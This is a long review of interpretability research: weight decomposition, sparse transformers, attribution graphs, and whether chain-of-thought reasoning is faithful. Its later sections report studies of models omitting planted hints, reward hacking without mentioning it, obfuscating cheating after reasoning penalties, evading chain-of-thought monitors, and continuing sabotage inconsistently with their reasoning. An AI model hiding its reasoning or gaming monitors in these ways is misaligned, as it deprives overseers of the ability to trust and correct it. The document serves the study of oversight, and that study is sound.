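In one example, the model is given "< u , v" and assigns a probability of 0.547 to ">". An explanation with just 14 subcomponents reproduced this prediction when all the others were absent, but failed completely when an adversary could choose which of the others to leave in. An explanation built to withstand such tests needed 162 subcomponents, even for the shorter prompt "< u". The 14-subcomponent explanation looks far more satisfying, but it leaves out most of the model's computation.

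The full decomposition describes the original network, because the subcomponents and Δ add up exactly to its weights. A short list of important subcomponents only approximates the network. Even the full list doesn't yet explain how the subcomponents interact inside the nonlinear steps.

### Larger models

The LessWrong post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale", but the first independent evidence is less encouraging. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied the approach to one weight matrix in Gemma-2-2B and one in Qwen-3-8B. They showed a language model four passages on which a component was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked for the odd one out. The language model's accuracy was 0.20 for the Gemma components and 0.22 for the Qwen components, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

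Their own method scored 0.62 and 0.57. It trains an autoencoder alongside the decomposition and switches each weight component on only when the matching latent is active. It also learns from the matrix's output, whereas the method of Bushnaq and colleagues uses the model's final output, many layers later. On Qwen, removing the components linked to one feature affected that feature 6.7 times as selectively as removing random components, compared with 0.9 times for the older method.

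To make these gains, Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the original weights and that unneeded ones be removable in any combination. They show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, and on Qwen a transcoder scored slightly higher than their components on the odd-one-out test, at 0.60. Their components are easier to read, but they form a substitute for the matrix and lack the properties that were supposed to make parameter decomposition more faithful than competing methods.

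By September 2026 the largest model that anyone had decomposed in full seems to have been GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. Cao and colleagues split all 72 matrices in its layers into 442,368 components. Under the stricter requirements, the largest was still the model with 67 million weights. Decomposing only part of a network takes less compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) looks only for the mechanisms that handle a chosen set of inputs, which might be enough for someone investigating a single behaviour.

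### Training a network to be simple

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to keep a network's computations separate from the start. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many computations.

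The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed the rest of the network at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that were equally good at predicting code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

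The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections, and it works as follows:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as a key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's signal as a value and copies it to the final position, where it determines which mark the model writes.

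Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Few explanations in interpretability have predicted a previously unseen failure, so this successful prediction is better evidence for the explanation than the circuit's size.

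Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total size, removing more weights makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models ease this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. Interpreting one small circuit took a researcher about a day, and circuits for harder tasks were less tidy.

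A circuit in a sparse model explains that model directly, with no reconstruction in between. But nobody uses such a model as a chatbot, and its circuits needn't resemble those in the models people do use. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations to and from those of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, then used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. The sparse model can therefore serve as an interpretable stand-in for the dense one, at least for a few simple behaviours, but such steering can't show that the dense model runs the same circuit.

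A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined the surviving weights one at a time and found that a substantial fraction can be explained individually, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70m. Using the same methods on dense models would first require a good way to split their weights.

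## Tracing how a model reached a single answer

To explain a particular answer, researchers need a list of the network's parts, and they also need to know which parts were active and how they affected one another. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a method for finding this out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. The best-known case is an addition problem that the model solved correctly, after which it incorrectly described how it had solved it.

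### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the features that led a model to choose one token, with arrows for their influence on one another. To build one, researchers first replace the model's MLPs with a transcoder, whose sparse features predict what comes out of an MLP from what goes in. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the third layer, this gives

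a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

where x₃ is the residual stream at that layer, a₁ to a₃ are the activations of the features that read at each of the first three layers, and ŷ₃ is the predicted MLP output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

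A model that runs on transcoder features alone is a poor copy of the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the copy matched the original's next token on only half the prompts, though the researchers had excluded the easy ones. They therefore add error terms for each prompt to make up whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention patterns, which set how much information each head takes from each position, at their original values. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. Shi and colleagues point out that the error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

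Fixing the attention patterns (and the factors used to rescale the stream) has another benefit. The only nonlinear steps left are the features' own thresholds, so the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions. The contribution of a source feature s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the combined strength of all the direct routes between them. If the source has an activation of 3 and the routes have a strength of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the target's input. Error terms also contribute, but nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

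Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so an algorithm prunes the graph. It rescales the inputs to each node to sum to 1 and multiplies the shares along each path. If one feature supplies half the input to a second, and the second supplies 40 per cent of the input to the answer, the first has an influence of 0.2 along that path. The algorithm adds up each feature's influence across all its paths and drops the features with little total influence. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

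The finished graph describes the copy, and what researchers learn from it applies to the original model only if the two work alike. For this reason, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the copy to a model organism in biology. Researchers therefore finish by suppressing a group of features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

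### How Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku answers "calc: 36+59=" using two main paths that run in parallel, rather than by recalling a memorised answer or by adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and numbers near 60 activate a feature for adding the two, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path works out the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

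Each path raises the scores of the answers that match its result, and both strongly raise the score of 95. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum. Here the estimate is 92, which is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85. The tens digit comes out as 9 instead of 8 without the model carrying a one, because the estimate is based on the whole numbers and already includes what the units add.

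The features for pairs of endings work like entries in a memorised addition table, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. A feature is active when its input exceeds a threshold, and that input is the sum of one amount that depends on the first number and another that depends on the second. The inputs for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 therefore have the same total as the inputs for 6 + 8 and 7 + 9. If a feature is active for both 6 + 9 and 7 + 8, whose sums end in 5, it must also be active for at least one of 6 + 8 and 7 + 9, whose sums don't. No single step can detect "ends in 5" directly, so the network first has to detect particular pairs.

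Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal activation.

| Features suppressed | Result |
|---|---|
| First number ends in 6 | The last-digit path weakens, the size path stays mostly intact, and the model answers 98 |
| Second number ends in 9 | The last-digit path weakens and the model answers 91 |
| Rough size of either number | The size path weakens and the last-digit path is unaffected |
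| The pair "6 and 9" | The model's likely answers spread over a range of about 5 |

These results support the claim that the paths are separate, but Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The answer 98 looks as if the model had added 9 to itself, but by the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92 rather than 91.

The "6 and 9" feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 and 9", the model predicted 1998. Haiku therefore seems to reuse the feature for addition in different contexts.

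### What Haiku said about its method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku the same sum in conversation. After it answered 95, they asked how it had got that. Haiku replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. They traced the answer of 95 in this conversation too, and found the same features as before.

This is direct evidence of a mismatch, because the researchers' account of how the answer arose didn't depend on what the model wrote. The reply is partly right, since Haiku did look up 6 + 9. But the reply also describes a carry and a separate sum of the tens, neither of which appears in the graph, and it leaves out the estimate.

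Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. Training shaped its way of adding only by rewarding correct predictions, and the text didn't describe the method that resulted. Anyone who learned addition at school could have written Haiku's reply without seeing its activations.

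Still, this is one reply about one sum from one model. The graph is incomplete, so the model might compute a carry in a part the transcoder didn't capture. The question was also ambiguous, because "how did you get that?" can be a request for a way to check the answer. And a model that can't report how it adds might still be able to report other states.

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested after-the-fact explanations on a larger scale by planting a cause in the prompt. Each multiple-choice question came with a claim that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This claim made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models tested mentioned the expert as a reason in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent. Incomplete explanations therefore also occur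 in models other than Haiku and on tasks other than arithmetic.

A model may have access to a cause that it leaves out of its explanation, since the explanation might draw on the same internal state without naming it. To check, Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction that represented which option the expert had named, and changed it while the model was explaining its answer. In the most promising case, this had a clear effect, larger than that of a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of it had little to do with the expert's choice. One model passed a test of this kind on one measure, although the edits being compared differed in size. It is still unclear whether the explanations draw on the original cause.

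The findings also may not apply to reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* that models doing multi-step arithmetic compute their answers as they write the steps.

### Other accounts of arithmetic

Other researchers have studied addition in language models with different tools and reached different conclusions. Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and together make the right answer more likely. Ameisen and colleagues largely agree, but add that the heuristics build on one another.

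Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models place numbers on a helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that this helix plays a causal role in addition. Adding the angles of 36 and 59 gives the angle of their sum. On a circle that repeats every ten numbers, neighboring numbers are 36 degrees apart, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, which is the same position as 180 degrees, where numbers ending in 5 are. On a second circle, which repeats every hundred, the angles add up to 129.6 + 212.4 = 342 degrees, the position of 95. Numbers on this circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise would leave only a rough estimate.

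The two circles serve much the same function as Haiku's two paths, and Ameisen and colleagues regard the accounts as partly compatible. The accounts differ on whether the network computes with angles or with entries in a table. In a review of circuit research for the website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other groups warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Training pushes a transcoder to preserve information but not shape, so it might turn one helix into many separate table entries, which would make the table partly a product of the transcoder.

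*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) conflicts more sharply with the account of Haiku. It describes a wide range of models in which separate groups of MLP neurons produce the units, tens and hundreds digits in parallel. On this account, the tens digit has its own circuit, whereas in Haiku it comes from an estimate of the whole sum.

A circuit for each digit still needs some way to carry, and the evidence on carrying is confusing. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests whether a Llama model stores a carry that it later uses. The test seemed to locate one in the middle layers when it used pairs of sums in which the carry always matched the tens digit of the answer. With randomly chosen pairs, the apparent carry failed the test completely.

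In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, when it was adding numbers, but could not reliably control them. Swapping the relevant part of an activation between two sums should have changed one digit of the answer. On 64 test pairs, the swap produced exactly the predicted answer 1.6 per cent of the time at one stage of training and 12.5 per cent at a later one. Replacing whole activations, a cruder method, never worked. Dalton notes that the model might store carries in a form these methods can't change, and that no circuit found so far updates carries correctly.

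Inside the network, a carry may be a continuous quantity that builds up from the digits, as *The Shape of Addition* (2026) treats it, rather than a simple yes or no. If so, a little noise could push it over the boundary between two digits and make the answer off by one, which *Close enough?* describes as a typical error in ten-digit sums. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that models look only one digit ahead. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, a model has to know whether the tens will produce a carry. The tens add up to 9, so this depends on the units, which are two places away. A model that looks only at the tens can't tell whether the answer begins with 3 or 4.

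Some of these accounts may be right about different models. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that networks trained from scratch on addition developed circular codes when answers were split over several tokens. When the whole answer was one token, several strategies worked, and the code depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) reports that analyses of some GPT-style models have also found components that specialise in carrying. Haiku's reply might therefore be closer to the truth if another model gave it. We can't judge a model's report of its own method by how sensible it sounds, or by what researchers found in a different network.

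### Networks that compensate for damage

Most of these accounts rely on removing or changing parts of a network, but networks can compensate for such changes. The simplest reason is redundancy. In the "exclusive or" network, for example, either of two active neurons could be enough to produce a yes.

In self-repair, another component changes its output in response to the damage. Suppose one attention head adds 2 to the score for "Quill" and a later head adds 0.5. When researchers ablate the first head, the second adds 2 instead. The score falls by only 0.5, so the first head looks a quarter as important as it was. Somebody who studied only the damaged network would also overestimate how much the second head normally adds.

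*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer seemed to take over its function. As a result, two measures of a layer's importance, its direct contribution to the output and the damage caused by removing it, agreed much less than one would expect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures self-repair for individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. Many heads in later layers showed it, though it rarely made up for the whole loss. It occurred even for heads in the last layer, where only a rescaling step and the final matrix come afterward in that model. The rescaling must therefore account for some of the repair, so not every case involves a backup component.

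Ablating one part at a time can therefore miss parts that matter. Ablating parts in pairs helps, but 100 components form 4,950 pairs, and a part may have more than one backup. An attribution graph avoids some of this problem because it describes the undamaged run, but testing the graph requires changing the run, and compensation could then make a correct graph look wrong. Ameisen and colleagues keep attention patterns fixed during their tests, which rules out compensation through redirected attention. They also push features below zero, which never happens in normal operation, so the tests are better at showing that a feature can influence an answer than at measuring how much it usually does.

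### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues write that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even in those the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

Attention is the most obvious gap. A graph shows the information that attention moves from one position to another, but not why a head attended to the first position. For a prompt like the one about Ada Quill, the graph would trace the answer "Quill" back to the earlier "Quill" but omit the matching of "Ada" with "Ada", which explains why the head attended there. Ameisen and colleagues had this problem with multiple-choice questions. Their graph showed that the model chose option B because some feature marked B as correct, but not how the model determined this.

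Error terms can also hide how a model reached its answer. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. The graphs also show only active features. If a model answers because something switched off a feature that usually makes it decline, that feature doesn't appear unless researchers already know to look for it.

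The copy and the original also respond somewhat differently to changes. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When the researchers made the same change in both models, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over many layers. The graphs are therefore less trustworthy for long chains of reasoning, where they would be most useful.

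Each graph also takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). A graph explains one token, so at three hours per graph, a 1,000-token answer would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Explaining how the model added 36 and 59 also doesn't necessarily explain how it adds in general.

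### Improvements since 2025

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) announced free software for tracing open models, so more people can now check the results. According to the Neuronpedia review, several groups have reproduced many of the original findings, and Neuronpedia users have made over 7,000 graphs. The models are mostly small, and the mechanisms found in them so far are often simpler than Haiku's.

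*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) begins to supply the missing account of attention. An attention score is a dot product between vectors at two positions, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features, one from each position. In the Ada example, one pair could be a feature for "Ada" at the end of the prompt and a feature for "preceded by Ada" at "Quill". With 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 pairs to consider for every head and every two positions. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* instead identifies the signals that direct attention in a single run of the original model, without a transcoder.

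Researchers have also begun to automate the labelling. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, propose a way to group related features. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that groups features by what activates them and how they affect the output. Language models then label the groups and score the labels, as they do for single neurons. ADAG finds its features using Arora and colleagues' neuron-based tracing, which doesn't need a separately trained copy of the MLPs.

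Long answers are still hard to trace, but some researchers now trace a model's written reasoning one step at a time. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) predicts whether each step is wrong from the overall structure of its graph, which avoids the need to interpret every feature. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens in each sentence to look for signs that the written reasoning doesn't match the computation behind it.

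## Comparing written reasoning with what drove the answer

Tracing a single answer takes hours and requires access to the model's weights. An easier test works on any model that shows its reasoning. Researchers put something in the prompt that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. Eftekharizadeh tested explanations that models gave after answering. Most researchers have tested the chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can therefore help produce it.

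### Planting a hint

Researchers ask a model multiple-choice questions and record its answers. They then repeat the questions with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. Among the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, they count how often its reasoning mentions the hint.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) ran an early version of this test on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, using 13 sets of reasoning problems. In one condition, the user suggested an answer. In another, the prompt began with worked examples in which the right answer was always A. When these cues pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations the researchers read that supported the biased answers, only one mentioned the bias.

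One problem asked whether the sentence "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the bias, the model wrote that Rooney is a footballer and that footballers shoot from outside the 18-yard box, so the sentence was plausible. With the bias, it wrote that the phrase isn't common in football and probably belongs to American football or golf, so the sentence was implausible.

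Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt told them to. Newer models learn in training to reason at length before they answer, and Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. The researchers used six kinds of hint, some harmless, like a user's suggestion, and others troubling, like a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. For the troubling hints, the rates were 20 and 29 per cent.

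These rates include a correction for chance, because models sometimes change their answers at random. Suppose that on 100 four-option questions, a model switches to the hinted option 50 times and to one of the other two options ten times. If random switches are spread evenly, about five of the 50 had nothing to do with the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 18 cases, the score should therefore be 18 out of 45 (40 per cent) instead of 18 out of 50 (36 per cent).

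Sonnet's reasoning averaged about 2,060 tokens when it omitted the hint and 1,440 when it mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving out the hints to save space. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions.

### Omission, rationalisation and idle text

Written reasoning can fail to show the reasoning pathway in at least three ways, and researchers often call all of them "unfaithful".

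The simplest mismatch is omission, where the written reasoning leaves out something that changed the answer. Everything else in it may still be true, and the model may have used it.

In after-the-fact rationalisation, the model settles on an answer and then writes an argument for it. The Rooney case looks like this, although the test can't show when the model settled on its answer. The cue may have made the model favour "implausible" from the start, or it may have made the model more likely to write a doubtful claim about football, which then led to the answer. In the second case the written argument did help cause the answer, and the failure is that the text doesn't mention the cue.

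The text can also be idle, meaning that the answer would have been the same without it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains an extreme example. Astra was asked to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse", but to think about anything else in its reasoning. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then gave the right answer. This text is clearly not an argument for the answer, but idle text that looks like one is more misleading.

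A hint test mainly detects omission. To find out whether the text is idle, researchers have to change the text.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered a model's reasoning in four ways and looked at what happened to its answers:

- They cut the reasoning off at different points and made the model answer immediately.
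- They inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
- They replaced the whole text with a row of dots.
- They reworded the first part and let the model finish it.

If the model gives the same answer after the cut, it apparently didn't need the missing text. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60 per cent of the time on a set of algebra problems.

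The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of written reasoning didn't come merely from the computation that extra tokens allow. Rewording the reasoning did little harm, which suggests the model wasn't using a code hidden in the exact phrasing. On most tasks, larger models depended on their reasoning less than smaller ones did. A model has less need to write out the working if it can already answer the question.

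These tests have the same weakness as ablation. If an answer stays the same after part of the written reasoning is cut, the written argument and a separate computation inside the network may each have been enough to produce it. An answer may also stay the same after a mistake is inserted because the model detected the mistake and did not use it. When an answer does change, the text affected it, but the text could still leave out a hint that also affected it.

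### Problems that need written working

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps it can compute for each token. Written reasoning gets around this limit because each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so the next pass can start from an intermediate result. If a problem needs more successive steps than the layers allow, the model has to write out some of the intermediate results.

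In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) defend written reasoning by distinguishing text that rationalises an answer from text that carries out the computation. A model can use a hint like "the answer is C" without writing anything about it, because the hint needs no working. Emmons and colleagues repeated earlier experiments but made the hidden behaviour harder, so that the models had to reason in writing to carry it out, and the models then revealed what they were doing. They argue that for catching a dangerous plan, whether the text reveals the plan matters more than whether the text is complete.

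Kudo and colleagues found that models compute multi-step arithmetic as they write the steps, which supports this view. In a newer experiment that also supports it, OpenAI gave models a programming job and a maths problem to solve secretly, and told them to hide the numerical answer in the code. The problems were chosen to take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them during the programming job, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions caught it every time. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed almost completely on some problems that it could usually solve. Neither model managed to do the reasoning unseen while writing unrelated text.

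The researchers had told the monitor to look for irrelevant maths, which is easier than spotting an unknown plan. Still, the result fits the general argument that a model can't leave out reasoning it needs to write down to reach its answer. This is less reassuring if the model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

### How much can models do silently?

One way to measure how much a model can reason without writing anything down is to make it answer immediately and find how hard the problems can get before it fails half the time. Researchers express the difficulty as the time a person would need, and call the result a time horizon. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) did this with easy competition problems in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. He estimated the times by asking Claude Opus 4.5 how long the median entrant in an American school competition would take,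 rather than by timing people. The minutes are therefore a rough scale of difficulty, and the model being tested answers in far less time.

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the silent horizon had doubled roughly every year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later measured Astra's silent horizon on maths problems at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. This 8.6-fold increase from one model to the next is slightly more than three doublings. The institute warned that Astra's figure may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

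A second estimate makes it less likely that contamination explains the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks, many of them unrelated to competition maths. It put the horizon between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell at what task length its success rate would fall to half. The same project had used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of about seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

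Astra's gains were large on tasks in which each step depends on the one before. One would expect a fixed number of layers to matter most on such tasks. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* covers questions that chain several facts together. Sol did badly on all the examples selected for comparison, while Astra did well on some and badly on others.

This makes the 2025 hint tests a weaker guide to current models, but it also weakens the defence of written reasoning. A hint that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use only by writing out several steps might be easy for Astra to use silently. To keep relying on Emmons and colleagues' argument, researchers have to measure again which tasks need written working for each new model.

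### What a monitor can learn from GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also measures how much an observer can learn from a model's reasoning, which it calls monitorability. A second model, the monitor, reads some of what the first model produced and answers a question about what the first model did. In some tests, researchers plant a hint and the monitor has to decide whether the hint influenced the answer. In others, a maths problem can only be solved with certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps. In a third group, the monitor has to judge the model's conduct, such as whether it cheated on a programming task.

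The score is the share of real cases the monitor detects, multiplied by the share of innocent ones it clears. A monitor that detects 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it clears no innocent cases.

When the monitor could read only the reasoning, it did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter texts. Astra often wrote little or nothing, and so left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but in two kinds of test it remained:

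- In one set of health questions, a planted patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them.
- In tests of destructive actions, the reasoning was similarly uninformative about the planted change.

This is the same pattern as in the Rooney example, in a model released more than three years later. OpenAI could detect the influence only by comparing many answers with and without the change. Someone reading a single piece of reasoning would have had no reason to suspect it.

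In programming tasks that couldn't be solved honestly, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment, but it does show that a monitor can miss a workaround the text mentions, partly because of how it is worded.

Monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, but that doesn't always mean Astra was more open. In one test, both models hid confidential figures in a document, and Astra was easier to catch because it hid them more clumsily.

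OpenAI also tested whether models could control their own reasoning on request, for instance by alternating capital and lower-case letters. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 1.7 per cent. A model that can control the form of its reasoning while still solving the problem may also be able to control what the reasoning reveals. In another test, just telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less, and sometimes nothing. Anthropic tests Claude Mythos 5.2 for the same ability, according to the review of the model's system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

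OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall. But the gap in the hint tests appeared without any such instruction, so Astra may be harder to check than Sol even if it behaves better.

### A penalty in the wrong place

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. Suppose a developer tries to stop a model from taking shortcuts by penalising it whenever its reasoning mentions one. If the model then mentions fewer shortcuts, anyone who reads only the reasoning will think the penalty is working, even if the model takes as many shortcuts as before.

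But a model can avoid such a penalty in two ways. It can stop taking shortcuts, or it can keep taking them and stop writing about them. The second way lets it keep any reward the shortcuts bring. Training strengthens whatever raises the score, so it can produce this behavior without the model planning to deceive anyone.

Researchers at OpenAI produced the second outcome by penalising a model when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but its reasoning stopped showing the intention.

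A developer can also expose the reasoning to such pressure by accident. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the code that assigned rewards had access to the chain of thought in about 8 per cent of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic doesn't know how much difference this made, but it found evidence that the model had sometimes considered how an evaluator would score its work without writing this down. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* describes a test in which Mythos Preview took over research tasks that someone had already begun to sabotage. It continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, and when it did, its actions were much more likely to be inconsistent with its written reasoning. Nobody has shown that the training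 mistake caused this.

Written reasoning can be incomplete even when developers avoid such mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained a model in six environments, each with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers, and didn't penalise it for mentioning the flaw. The model exploited the flaw on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six environments it mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning either. It is still investigating why Astra gained so much control over its written reasoning, but has found that this control grew along with Astra's ability to work without writing its reasoning out.

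### What a planted hint can't tell us

The rate of 25 per cent applies to one kind of cause, hints that researchers chose because they were easy to plant and strong enough to change answers. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of a model's ordinary reasoning is false. A model can usually use such a hint without writing about it. A long proof is very different, because the model has to write out many of the steps to reach the end.

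A high rate would also be limited evidence. A developer could train a model to mention every suggestion from a user. The model would do well on the test, but its written reasoning might still omit a stereotype or a partly memorized web page that affected its answer. On an ordinary question, nobody has a list of the causes to compare with the written reasoning.

The cause of a single answer is also hard to identify. If a hint raises the chance of option C from 30 to 80 per cent, about 30 of every 80 C answers would have occurred anyway. Reasoning that omits the hint might be complete in those cases, but no one can tell which ones they are. Reasoning can also mention a hint without disclosing that it influenced the answer. For example, a model can write that the user suggested C and that it will consider the question independently, then choose C because of the suggestion.

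In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. They counted a pair only when the contradiction was systematic. The rate was 13 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Sonnet had left most of the hints out of its reasoning in Chen and colleagues' test, so the two methods give very different impressions of it. Paired questions detect only biases strong enough to make a model contradict itself, and would miss one that affected both answers consistently.

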